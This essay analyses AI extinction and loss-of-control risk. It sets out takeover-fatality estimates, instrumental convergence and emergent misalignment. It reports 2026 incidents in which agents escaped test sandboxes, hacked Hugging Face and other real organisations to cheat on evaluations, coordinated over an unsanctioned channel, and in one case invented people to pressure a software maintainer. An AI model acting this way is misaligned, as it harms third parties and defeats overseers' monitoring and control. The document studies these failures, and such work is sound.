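|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | Terrorists use AI to design a pandemic that kills 100 million people | A dictator uses obedient AI to make a regime permanent | Attackers use AI to design a pandemic that kills everyone |
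| **No** | An AI locks staff out of hospitals and ports until engineers rebuild the systems | A machine government rules forever and kills nobody | An AI takes over and everyone dies |

The two deliberate pandemics in the table are cases of misuse and need no loss of control. The official definitions concern control of the AI, not of the virus, and in both cases the AI follows its users' instructions. In the worst case, misuse could kill everyone even if every AI system in the world remained obedient. The two pandemics are not equally plausible, because killing every human being is much harder than killing 100 million people.

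The dictator scenario doesn't fit the 2025 or 2026 definition of loss of control either, because both require that no one control the AI, and the dictator does. Most people living under the dictator would hardly notice a difference from the machine government. But safeguards that make an AI obey its owner would help prevent the machine government, and they could strengthen the dictator's position.

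The machine government is a permanent loss of control under every definition, but it isn't extinction. Someone who cares only about welfare wouldn't consider comfortable lives under machine rule a catastrophe, and so would remove this case from the table.

Permanent loss of control can also be mild. Copies of a rogue AI might survive indefinitely on neglected computers, as some old computer worms have, without being able to do serious damage. Perhaps nobody could ever remove them all, but humanity would carry on. Permanently losing control of an AI therefore means losing control of the future only if the AI is powerful enough to decide what happens to people.

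As Axios uses the word, "doom" covers both rows, while "extinction" covers only the last column and "loss of control" only the bottom row.

Some people in the industry think a disaster that people survive could prevent a worse one. According to Gardels, Russell told an interviewer that the head of one AI company doesn't expect governments to step in until there is a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive regarded this as the best case, because without it a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe might come later. This reasoning assumes that the first disaster would be no worse than Chernobyl.

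### Does loss of control lead to extinction?

Warnings about extinction often depend on the bottom row of the table, particularly the idea that an AI takeover would kill everyone. Christiano (2026) comes close to this claim in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he writes, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and in that case "most people could die".

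He expects the loss of control but is much less confident about the deaths, saying only that most people could die. A prediction of extinction would need separate arguments that the deaths would happen and that they would include everyone.

Christiano's figures are also estimates of losing control, not of how likely people are to die. In a footnote, he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He calls these numbers a way of stating his beliefs, not the output of a model. By November, in an interview published by Patel (2026) as *Paul Christiano*, he was describing the risk that AI takes over or disempowers humanity within a year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed.

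In a lecture in Toronto, he said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). This could be true even if humanity survived. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for roughly a quarter of deaths there, so an AI accident would only need to be somewhat more likely than that to come first, and most of the audience could still die of something else.

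The main argument that losing control of AI would lead to extinction is based on indifference. According to *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, an AI that didn't care at all about people or other sentient life would destroy all of it, even without hating anyone. Almost any large project would give a superintelligence reason to take energy and materials from the planet people need to live on. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. It argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that "the expected outcome is human extinction".

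In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt accepts much of this but reaches a different conclusion. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power and asks how many people die. He agrees that everyone would die if the AIs had no reason to keep people alive, probably as a side effect of industry on a scale that could boil the oceans. But he thinks a very small reason would be enough, because the AIs would give up so little by sparing people. Doing so would probably delay their expansion by less than a month, and he estimates that they would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space.

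The small reason might be a slight concern for people left over from training or, more speculatively, the prospect that other civilisations would reward the AIs for sparing humanity. Greenblatt puts the chance that the AIs have at least a slight motivation at about 85%. He puts the chance that this motivation wouldn't be enough at 20%, for instance because the AIs are in a hurry, because rival AIs are racing each other and can't risk the delay, or because they never get around to such a minor priority. This gives roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AIs have a slight motivation and that it is enough to protect people from their industry.

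After further adjustments, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them, and about 5% for the takeover itself, since killing people could make it easier to seize or keep power. Weaker AIs would probably have to kill more people to be sure of winning. The total is about 25%, and in the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die on average. Overall, he expects roughly half of the people alive at the time to die.

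Greenblatt defines death more broadly than usual, to include changing someone so much without their consent that they effectively become a different person. His 25% estimate therefore covers some futures in which human bodies are still alive. Survival could also be grim, since an AI that cared only slightly about people might put them in a shelter and wreck the rest of the planet.

He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and the result depends heavily on the 85% figure. A reader who commented on the post accepted the basic argument but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Using that figure instead, the chance that slight motivation protects people falls from about 70% to around 10%, and extinction becomes the most likely result of a takeover. No misaligned superintelligence has taken over the world, so neither estimate can be checked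 against past cases. The claim that an AI takeover would kill everyone depends on a premise about the AI's motives that people who fear takeover dispute among themselves.

### Splitting the risk

Suppose that the chance of a permanent loss of control is 20% and that, if it happens, the chance of extinction is 25%, as in Greenblatt's estimate for a takeover. The chance of both is 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%. That leaves a 15% chance that people lose control permanently and some of them survive. The split changes a great deal with the second number, even though the chance of losing control stays the same:

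| Chance of extinction if people permanently lose control | Extinction | Permanent loss of control with survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 18% |
| 25% | 5% | 15% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% |

The risk to any particular person differs from both the risk of takeover and the risk of extinction. If a takeover would kill half of all people on average, a 20% chance of takeover gives each person a 10% chance of dying in one, twice the 5% chance of extinction. The extra risk comes from takeovers that kill many people but not everyone. Someone worried mainly about their own children could reasonably care more about the 10% than the 5%.

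Even the 5% leaves out part of the risk of extinction from AI, the part in the top row of the earlier table. Christiano's guesses from 2023 show how much that row could matter. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most people die because of one at 11%. He also gave a 9% chance that most people die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism, when powerful AI arrives or soon afterwards. Nearly half of his estimated risk of mass death therefore involved no takeover. He warned that he might give quite different numbers on another day.

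Greenblatt doesn't think it matters very much whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction, because in both cases people would lose their say over the future, which would probably be much worse as a result, and it makes sense to try to prevent the takeover. This is reasonable advice for someone deciding whether to work on the problem, but it is less helpful for deciding what to call it, since "extinction" would describe nine in ten takeovers if the chance is 90% and only one in ten if it is 10%.

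## Systems that nobody consciously designed

"Nobody consciously designed it" describes a cause, while extinction and loss of control are outcomes. The description applies to a chatbot that flatters its users as well as a superintelligence that kills everyone, so it can be accurate even if AI never threatens human survival. But people do design much of an AI model, and the description is misleading if it hides that.

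### What people choose and what training produces

The developers of a language model choose its training data and its architecture, meaning how many adjustable numbers the network has and how they feed into one another. They also choose the objective, the score that training is meant to improve, such as how well the network predicts the next word or how highly people rate its answers. After training, they or their customers decide which tools the model can use, which files and accounts it can reach, and who has access to it.

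The training program sets the values of the network's billions of numbers, which researchers call weights. Nobody chooses these values or writes the procedures and behaviour that result from them. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives flattery as an example. Developers wanted models that help users, but training often rewarded answers that flattered users instead. The data didn't distinguish between helping users and getting their approval, and the models ended up with something like an urge to please.

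Yudkowsky and Soares compare developers to natural selection. Squirrels hoard nuts because squirrels with that urge survived more winters, not because they understand what winter is. The comparison explains well how such an urge arises, but it describes the developers' role poorly. Nobody directs evolution, while developers choose the data, test the model before release and retrain it if they don't like the results. *Taking Turing by Surprise* (2018), a paper on computers in morally sensitive settings, points out that people play a decisive part in designing both a learning system and, to a varying extent, its data. Developers may be more like dog breeders, who know what they want and choose which animals to mate, but don't write the genes and sometimes get a dog with the looks they wanted and bad hips.

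### Opaque, unpredictable, unintended, uncontrolled

People who call AI a "black box" or say that it is "out of control" often have several different properties in mind. A system can have any one of these four without the others:

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | Its makers can't explain its behaviour by inspecting how it works inside | A circuit that produces the signal its makers wanted, though they can't work out how |
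| Unpredictable | People can't tell in advance what it will do | A short program by Alan Turing whose answers nobody else could guess |
| Unintended | It does something its makers didn't want | A simple spam filter that deletes a few real emails, about as many as its makers expected |
| Uncontrolled | Nobody can stop or redirect it | An unguided rocket after launch, flying where its crew aimed it |

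*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a program that Turing ran on a computer in Manchester. It used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to predict its answer to a new number from its earlier replies. He knew every instruction in the program, so it wasn't opaque.

Unforeseen behaviour is both unintended and unpredicted, so the spam filter's mistakes don't count. A chatbot's invented facts no longer count either, at least as a general problem, because developers know it will invent some, and they measure how often it does.

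### A radio and a sepsis alarm

The circuit in the table comes from Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002). Paul Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the timing. Layzell wanted to do without one, and instead of designing the circuit he had a computer program evolve it. The program tried out different patterns of connections between ten transistors on a real circuit board, scored each one's output, and recombined the best patterns to make the next generation. For any output above 60 swings a second, the score was:

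*score = a + k × (f<sub>min</sub> ÷ f<sub>max</sub>) × (f<sub>target</sub> − |f<sub>target</sub> − f|)*

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency over 20 measurements, *f<sub>min</sub>* and *f<sub>max</sub>* are the lowest and highest of those measurements, and *k* is a constant. The fraction raises the score for a steady output, and the final bracket raises it for one close to the target. Layzell included *a* so that early circuits could score points without oscillating, because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate.

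Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Bird and Layzell had great difficulty understanding how these circuits worked. A simulation of one didn't oscillate, and replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

Other circuits got high scores without oscillating steadily. They seem to have picked up radio signals from nearby PCs and amplified them. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the signals were stable enough during the two milliseconds of measurement to score well. The score doesn't depend on where a signal comes from, so a circuit could score well by acting as a radio instead of an oscillator.

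The researchers could therefore explain the cheating circuits better than the ones that worked as intended. An opaque system won't necessarily misbehave, but its opacity can hide what it depends on. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, and nobody could have learned of this dependence from their scores.

Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, cites the radio as an example of getting what you asked for but not what you wanted. She argues that a general AI would be more opaque and more powerful, so its surprises would probably be far worse. The experiment supports the claim that such surprises happen, but it isn't evidence of how bad they would be, because the worst the circuit could do was fail to oscillate.

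The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes what went wrong. The model's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat the sepsis. The tool looked accurate on past records partly because it was detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. In hospitals, it was supposed to raise the alarm before a doctor noticed, but it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed staff with false alerts.

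Presumably nobody at Epic wanted or expected this. But the error came from an ordinary human decision about which data to use, and somebody could have found it, and so foreseen the failure, by asking whether each fact would be available when the model made its prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor do say such errors are hard to catch in complex models that draw on many kinds of data.

### Can a machine surprise the person who programmed it?

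In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote of the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing took up a version of her objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", which he blamed on his own hurried calculations. He argued that people who think machines can't surprise them wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

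*What got lost in translation*, a 2021 commentary, calls it peculiar that Turing turned a remark about originality into one about surprise. The complaint matters to whether computers are creative. For safety, surprise matters more, because an unoriginal machine can still do something dangerous that nobody expected. The weakness in Turing's reply is that more careful arithmetic would have prevented his surprises. Such care can't prevent surprises from a modern model, because the calculation behind a single answer is far too long for anyone to do by hand.

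Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made a stronger claim in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but worried that they might understand it too late. A car can hit a wall before its driver reacts, even though nothing about the car is mysterious. An off switch isn't enough if the machine works so fast that nobody knows when to press it. He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the patient can't stand because the brain gets no signals about the body's position.

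Wiener also worried that a machine might be given the wrong objective. An army might train a machine on war games whose rules for winning don't match what the country wants. The machine could then win on points at the cost of national survival. If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they must be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

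His main example of a machine that had escaped its maker's full control was a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had described it in the company's research journal in 1959. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position by adding up features, such as the difference in pieces, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel supplied the rules, a sense of direction and a list of possible features that he called "redundant and incomplete". The program worked out the weights by playing, and after eight to ten hours of play it could beat Samuel.

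Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer set. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes how newspapers reported both sides and presented Wiener as a new Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who predicted that machines would rule people.

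Samuel was right that no magic is involved. A language model does arithmetic, and its behaviour comes entirely from its code, its data and what its users type. If "put in" means only this, his reply is still true. But programmers may not know what they have put in. Samuel's own program beat him using weights that he hadn't specified and couldn't have supplied.

His exception for malfunctions doesn't help much. Turing had already distinguished errors of functioning, which are mechanical or electrical faults, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine that works perfectly produces a wrong answer. The sepsis tool made errors of conclusion, since its hardware worked and its software applied its weights correctly.

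The part about intentions holds up least well today. Samuel did fix the most important part of his program's objective, that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He noted that if he had told the program the opposite, it would have learned to give its pieces away, and would only have got better at it. So his learning machine's goals did depend heavily on its programmer. But Samuel contrasted his method with another, in which a randomly connected network learns from rewards and punishments. He thought that approach could lead to general-purpose learning machines but was far from practical. Today's language models are much closer to that network than to his checkers program. Their developers don't give them a list of features to weigh, and the flattery described above resulted from what the developers rewarded, not from what they intended.

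Samuel never changed his mind. In comments on an early paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". His point about who deserves the blame is much more convincing than his claim about where a machine's behaviour comes from.

### The modern argument, premise by premise

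The modern version of Wiener's warning goes roughly like this:

1. Training produces behaviour that nobody wrote.
2. Developers can't read that behaviour from the weights.
3. Tests cover only a small part of what a system will encounter.
4. The more a system has the power to do, the more a surprise can cost.
5. We should therefore expect serious harm that nobody foresaw.

#### Behaviour that nobody wrote

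In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published an example of this, which they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that they took models that already behaved well and trained them further on conversations in which an assistant supplied code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a Chinese coding model.

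The training used 6,000 examples. On eight questions the researchers had selected, the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model gave none. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%. Some of the misaligned answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans.

Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code when the conversation made clear that it was for teaching. The faulty code therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the assistant's apparent motive for writing it seems to have mattered too.

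The experiment supports the premise well because nobody instructed the model to be hostile. It is less clear how often this would happen outside a laboratory, since the researchers chose uniformly bad data and most of the retrained model's answers were still acceptable. Publishing the result also made this failure foreseeable, because developers now know to look for it. The argument depends on new surprises continuing to turn up as developers learn about the old ones. The history so far suggests that they will, but doesn't guarantee it.

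#### Reading the weights

The claim that developers can't read behaviour from the weights is too strong. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside models that was linked to emergent misalignment, and they could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by strengthening or weakening that pattern. Researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which a Claude model planned a rhyme and added two numbers. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing.

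So developers can explain some behaviour, mostly after somebody has noticed it and decided to investigate. This helps with repairs, but it doesn't let them examine a new model and list everything harmful that it might do. Wiener's point about timing still applies, because an explanation that takes researchers months comes too late to stop an agent that finishes its task in minutes.

Developers can also monitor what an agent does as it works, but many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026).

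#### What tests can rule out

Even checkers has far too many possibilities to test one by one. Samuel estimated that exploring every path through the game would mean considering about 10<sup>40</sup> moves, which would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries at three moves per nanosecond. Conversations have no fixed board and no short list of legal moves, so there are vastly more possible conversations than games of checkers.

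Testers don't need to try everything, however, just as pollsters don't need to ask every voter. Suppose that an agent completes 10,000 test tasks, chosen at random from the kind it will do in real use, without a serious error. By a standard statistical rule, testers can then be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3 in 10,000. That is reassuring for one user, but if people give the agent 10 million tasks, the same result is compatible with nearly 3,000 serious errors.

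This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is often the harder condition to meet. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers apparently hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Google's Gemini image generator had seemingly never been tested on historical figures. Both failures look obvious in hindsight. They show that companies miss things, but also that some supposedly "unforeseeable" behaviour was missed because nobody tested for it.

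#### Wider powers

A wrong answer in a chat window does little harm if the reader checks it. The same mistake can do more harm if the model is an agent that can delete files or send money, and the incidents of 2026 involved agents that could reach other organisations' computers. This premise is close to common sense, but developers and their customers decide what an agent has permission to do, and they can withhold the most dangerous powers until they have better evidence.

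Regulators can also limit the damage without knowing what will cause it. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, American regulators added new stock-market cut-offs that work whether a faulty algorithm or human panic starts the crash. In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI adoption in safety-critical fields has been slow, partly because regulators demand evidence. This argument is weaker for general-purpose agents, which a company can connect to its own systems in an afternoon.

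#### What follows

The four premises make unforeseen behaviour likely, but that behaviour may be harmless. Samuel's program, for example, surprised him by playing well. To conclude that serious harm is likely, you also need to estimate how many surprises are dangerous and how many of the dangerous ones people would miss. If one in a thousand of the 3,000 errors above caused a disaster, there would be three disasters, but if safeguards stopped all but one in a million, there would probably be none.

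The argument gives good reason to expect some serious accidents as agents become more common and more powerful. It doesn't include a numerical estimate, and further steps would be needed for such an accident to lead to human extinction.

### What developers can predict

Developers can forecast some things about a model remarkably well. As they use more computing power in training, the model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 used this formula:

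*L = a × C<sup>b</sup> + c*

*L* is the average error, *C* is the amount of computation, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. Because *b* is negative, the error falls as *C* grows. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

But forecasters can't tell from a low average error which new abilities or bad habits a model will have. The same report said that some abilities remained hard to predict. Similarly, a life insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year but not which ones.

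Reliable averages are enough for an insurer, and for AI failures that are frequent, small and independent of one another, such as mistakes in a translation service. A company can measure the rate, decide whether it is acceptable and compensate the people affected. Averages are much less useful when one rare failure could outweigh all the others, because a model can have an excellent record until it happens. Much of the disagreement about whether AI is "predictable" is about which of these situations we are in. The smooth curves can reasonably reassure someone who expects many small failures, but someone who fears a single enormous one can reasonably find little comfort in them.

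### Does "nobody designed it" let people off?

Critics of this framing can borrow Samuel's complaint about blaming the computer. If a company says that nobody designed its model's behaviour, it can sound as if nobody is responsible for the consequences. But people made the important decisions in every case above. Layzell decided to reward a strong signal even if it was only noise. Somebody let the sepsis model use prescriptions. When an agent deletes a database, somebody has given it permission to. "Grown" fairly describes a model's weights, but people still decide whether to connect the model to a hospital.

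The reply is that people can be to blame for harm they didn't foresee. In many legal systems, negligence depends on whether a reasonable person would have taken more care, and the defendant doesn't have to have predicted exactly how the accident would happen. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in 1947. A person is careless if

*B < P × L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that an agent has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and that a $1 million safeguard would prevent it. The expected loss is $10 million, so leaving out the safeguard is negligent by this test. Nobody needs to know which strange thing the agent would have done.

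On this view, saying that nobody could have foreseen a system's behavior is a poor excuse. A developer who knows that trained systems regularly do things nobody planned can foresee that the next one might too, and so has a reason to test it longer, give it fewer powers or delay its release.

Negligence doesn't cover every case. The formula requires a probability, and for a new kind of failure there may be no sensible way to estimate one. Responsibility can also be hard to divide between the company that trained a model, the business that gave it access to customer accounts and the employee who assigned it the task. And sometimes harm will happen even though everyone took reasonable care. Under common law, people who keep tigers are generally liable for the injuries the animals cause, however good the cage was. Lawmakers would have to decide whether AI developers should be liable in the same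 way. Such a rule could apply even if nobody designed the system to behave as it did.

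## From an unforeseen failure to human extinction

Critics who think "extinction" overstates the danger usually accept that AI agents will do harmful things nobody planned. They object that such harm is far from killing everyone on Earth, and that warnings of extinction skip most of the steps in between. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) takes the danger seriously but agrees that those steps can't be skipped. People live in scattered places and different circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster wouldn't automatically kill them all. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and evidence for one step isn't evidence for the others.

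### The missing premises

For an unforeseen failure to end in extinction, at least four more things have to be true:

- The AI is capable enough to do harm on a global scale.
- The harm persists until nobody is left, either because the AI keeps pursuing a harmful aim or because the effects of its actions don't stop.
- The AI has physical means of killing people, such as machines it controls or humans who do the work for it.
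- Every human response fails, from prevention and shutdown to hiding on a remote island.

A war that kills billions requires capability and weapons, whereas extinction requires every response to fail, including the efforts to survive of a few thousand people whom nobody else was trying to save.

Long chains of premises tend to look improbable. If each of these four had a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6%. But *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several authors who think it is a mistake to read the argument as a single chain and prefer a fault tree, the diagram engineers use to map all the ways a plant could fail. If there were ten independent paths to extinction, each with a 6% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be nearly 50%.

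The paths aren't independent, though. Many require a superintelligence, and none leads to extinction unless it reaches the last survivors. If superintelligence is impossible, or if some people would survive almost anything, many paths are ruled out at once.

### Extinction as a side effect

The idea that a superintelligence could kill everyone out of indifference does not explain where its aims would come from. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that a superintelligence would pursue something that seems "pointless and alien" to us, and that "our extinction would be a side effect".

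They start with the urges that training produces without anyone choosing them, such as the urge to flatter. Such an urge is a proxy that matches what the trainers wanted only roughly, and only in conditions like those of training. They compare it to the human taste for sweet food. Sweetness was a good guide to nutrition for our ancestors, but people learned to make food much sweeter than anything they could gather, and now the tastiest things are bad for us. The proxy stopped serving its purpose when people gained more options, and a superintelligence would have far more options than we do. An AI with an urge for approval might find, for example, that it gets the most approval by building billions of simple machines that press a thumbs-up button. It would then have a use for our land and electricity but not for us, and it could harm us by taking them without being hostile, much as people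 harm frogs when they drain a marsh to build houses.

The argument for persistence is known as instrumental convergence. As Swoboda and colleagues explain it, some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. An AI is more likely to achieve its goals if it stays switched on, acquires resources and prevents anyone from changing those goals. AIs with very different strange aims could therefore all resist being shut down. Sienicki and Sienicki add that this depends on the system and its constraints, so not every capable AI must seek power.

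The comparison with food supports a weaker conclusion than the one Yudkowsky and Soares draw. Sweet food has made many people ill, but most of us still eat some vegetables and care about our health. For the AI to cause extinction, its aims must be so far from ours that it gives no weight to keeping people alive, and Greenblatt's estimates of deaths in a takeover cast doubt on that. The argument also assumes an AI that is already superintelligent and free to use the planet as it likes. It explains why such an AI might not spare us, but not how the AI would get into that position.

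### What happened in the summer of 2026

Four disclosures in July and August 2026 provide a partial test, because they describe real agents that acted outside their makers' systems in ways the makers didn't want.

In the best-known case, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another through a channel they weren't supposed to have. Many agents already had an answer from cheating but kept going for days because they wrongly inferred that the scoring would also check their method, so the break-in gained them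 nothing.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material to a public page. OpenAI's customers weren't affected. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face shut the intruders out after two days and reported them to law enforcement without knowing who they were. The agents then took over part of OpenAI's own research systems before a security alert on 19 July led staff to stop the tests. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.

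Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models had got into the real systems of three organisations. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, the models' instructions wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data, and continued its attack after recognising that the company was real. Another model released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A third stopped by itself after concluding that its target was real. The earliest incidents took place in April, but Anthropic didn't discover them until July, and the two organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything.

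Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, in which a model found ways around another company's digital security, according to ABC News.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in late July. It had given agents internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out how dangerous the models could be. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst sequence, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert and found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing it.

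One possible excuse is that the model mistook real people for characters in an exercise. AISI couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and AISI's early analysis gave mixed results. In a number of runs, mistakes in the setup also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. But in some runs it behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October, returned to why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack.

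The incidents support some premises of the argument for extinction risk much better than others. The evidence for persistence is strong. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the whole group, as instrumental convergence predicts. But the agents were trying to pass a test, which is a goal people would recognise. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and some of OpenAI's agents refused to join in. The agents were capable enough to break into a technology company, but that is far short of global harm, and they had no physical means of hurting anyone.

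Human responses were slow, but they worked. A team at OpenAI had seen warning signs in late May, and the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know what those signs meant. Once staff understood what was happening, they were able to stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this kind of contest with a simple formula:

*G = C<sub>AI</sub> − C<sub>control</sub>*

*C<sub>AI</sub>* is the relevant capabilities of AI systems, *C<sub>control</sub>* is people's capacity to monitor and interrupt them, and *G* is the gap between the two. Nobody has a scale for measuring either capabilities or control, and a widening gap isn't necessarily dangerous if safeguards have plenty of margin. Still, AISI's mistake fits the formula well. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

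### Is the danger a design choice?

Cal Newport thinks the danger is real but narrow. According to Newport, Anthropic's employees say "AI" when they are really worried about one type of agent, and he compares building one to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. Such an agent has hacking tools, a model without the usual guardrails, and few or no checks on what it executes, and it runs unsupervised for a long time, sometimes days.

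Ordinary coding agents, by contrast, run on software that blocks long lists of commands, even if the model suggests them. OpenAI found no high-severity incidents when it scanned tens of millions of records of such agents at work. Newport wants companies to stop building the dangerous type. He thinks this would cost OpenAI and Anthropic almost nothing, since most of what their customers want doesn't require such agents. In his view, the companies persist because they are obsessed with superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he calls the Hugging Face attack a good example of what to expect if they carry on, which is "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

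The summer's incidents mostly support him. The OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases all took place in hacking tests with weakened safeguards. When OpenAI repeated its test with the setup ChatGPT customers use, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Monitoring the company already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

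But some of the behaviour had begun earlier, during training on tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software but instead got hold of the original and copied it. Training rewarded this sort of cheating, which may have made the models more likely to cheat in the hacking tests. A persistent agent with an ordinary computer may become dangerous even without hacking tools.

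The boundary of Newport's category is also unclear. Benthall, who thinks Newport has identified the main issue, asks how long an agent must run, and how dangerous its tools must be, before it counts as the type Newport wants to ban. Customers will often prefer an agent that can work longer with less supervision, so ordinary products may drift towards that type.

A company that abandons a design can't make other developers abandon it. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including some that anyone can download, to have comparable abilities soon. Someone also has to find out what a new model could do for a criminal, and a test can't measure the model's hacking ability without letting it hack. Newport could fairly answer that such tests need better containment, which AISI and both companies say they are now building.

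### How far away is superintelligence?

Newport is confident that the harm will stop at cyber mayhem because he thinks superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away", if it is possible at all. He argues that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough, and that the idea of models discovering the rest for themselves is a Silicon Valley trope from the 1960s. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, is similarly sceptical of what he calls the classic chain, in which an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself faster and faster) leads to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. He thinks a speculative bubble has inflated the idea.

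However, we can't predict how long the missing innovations will take just from how many there are. Fifty innovations might take human researchers a century, but much less time if AI does most of the research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages of a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up its own development, are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering.

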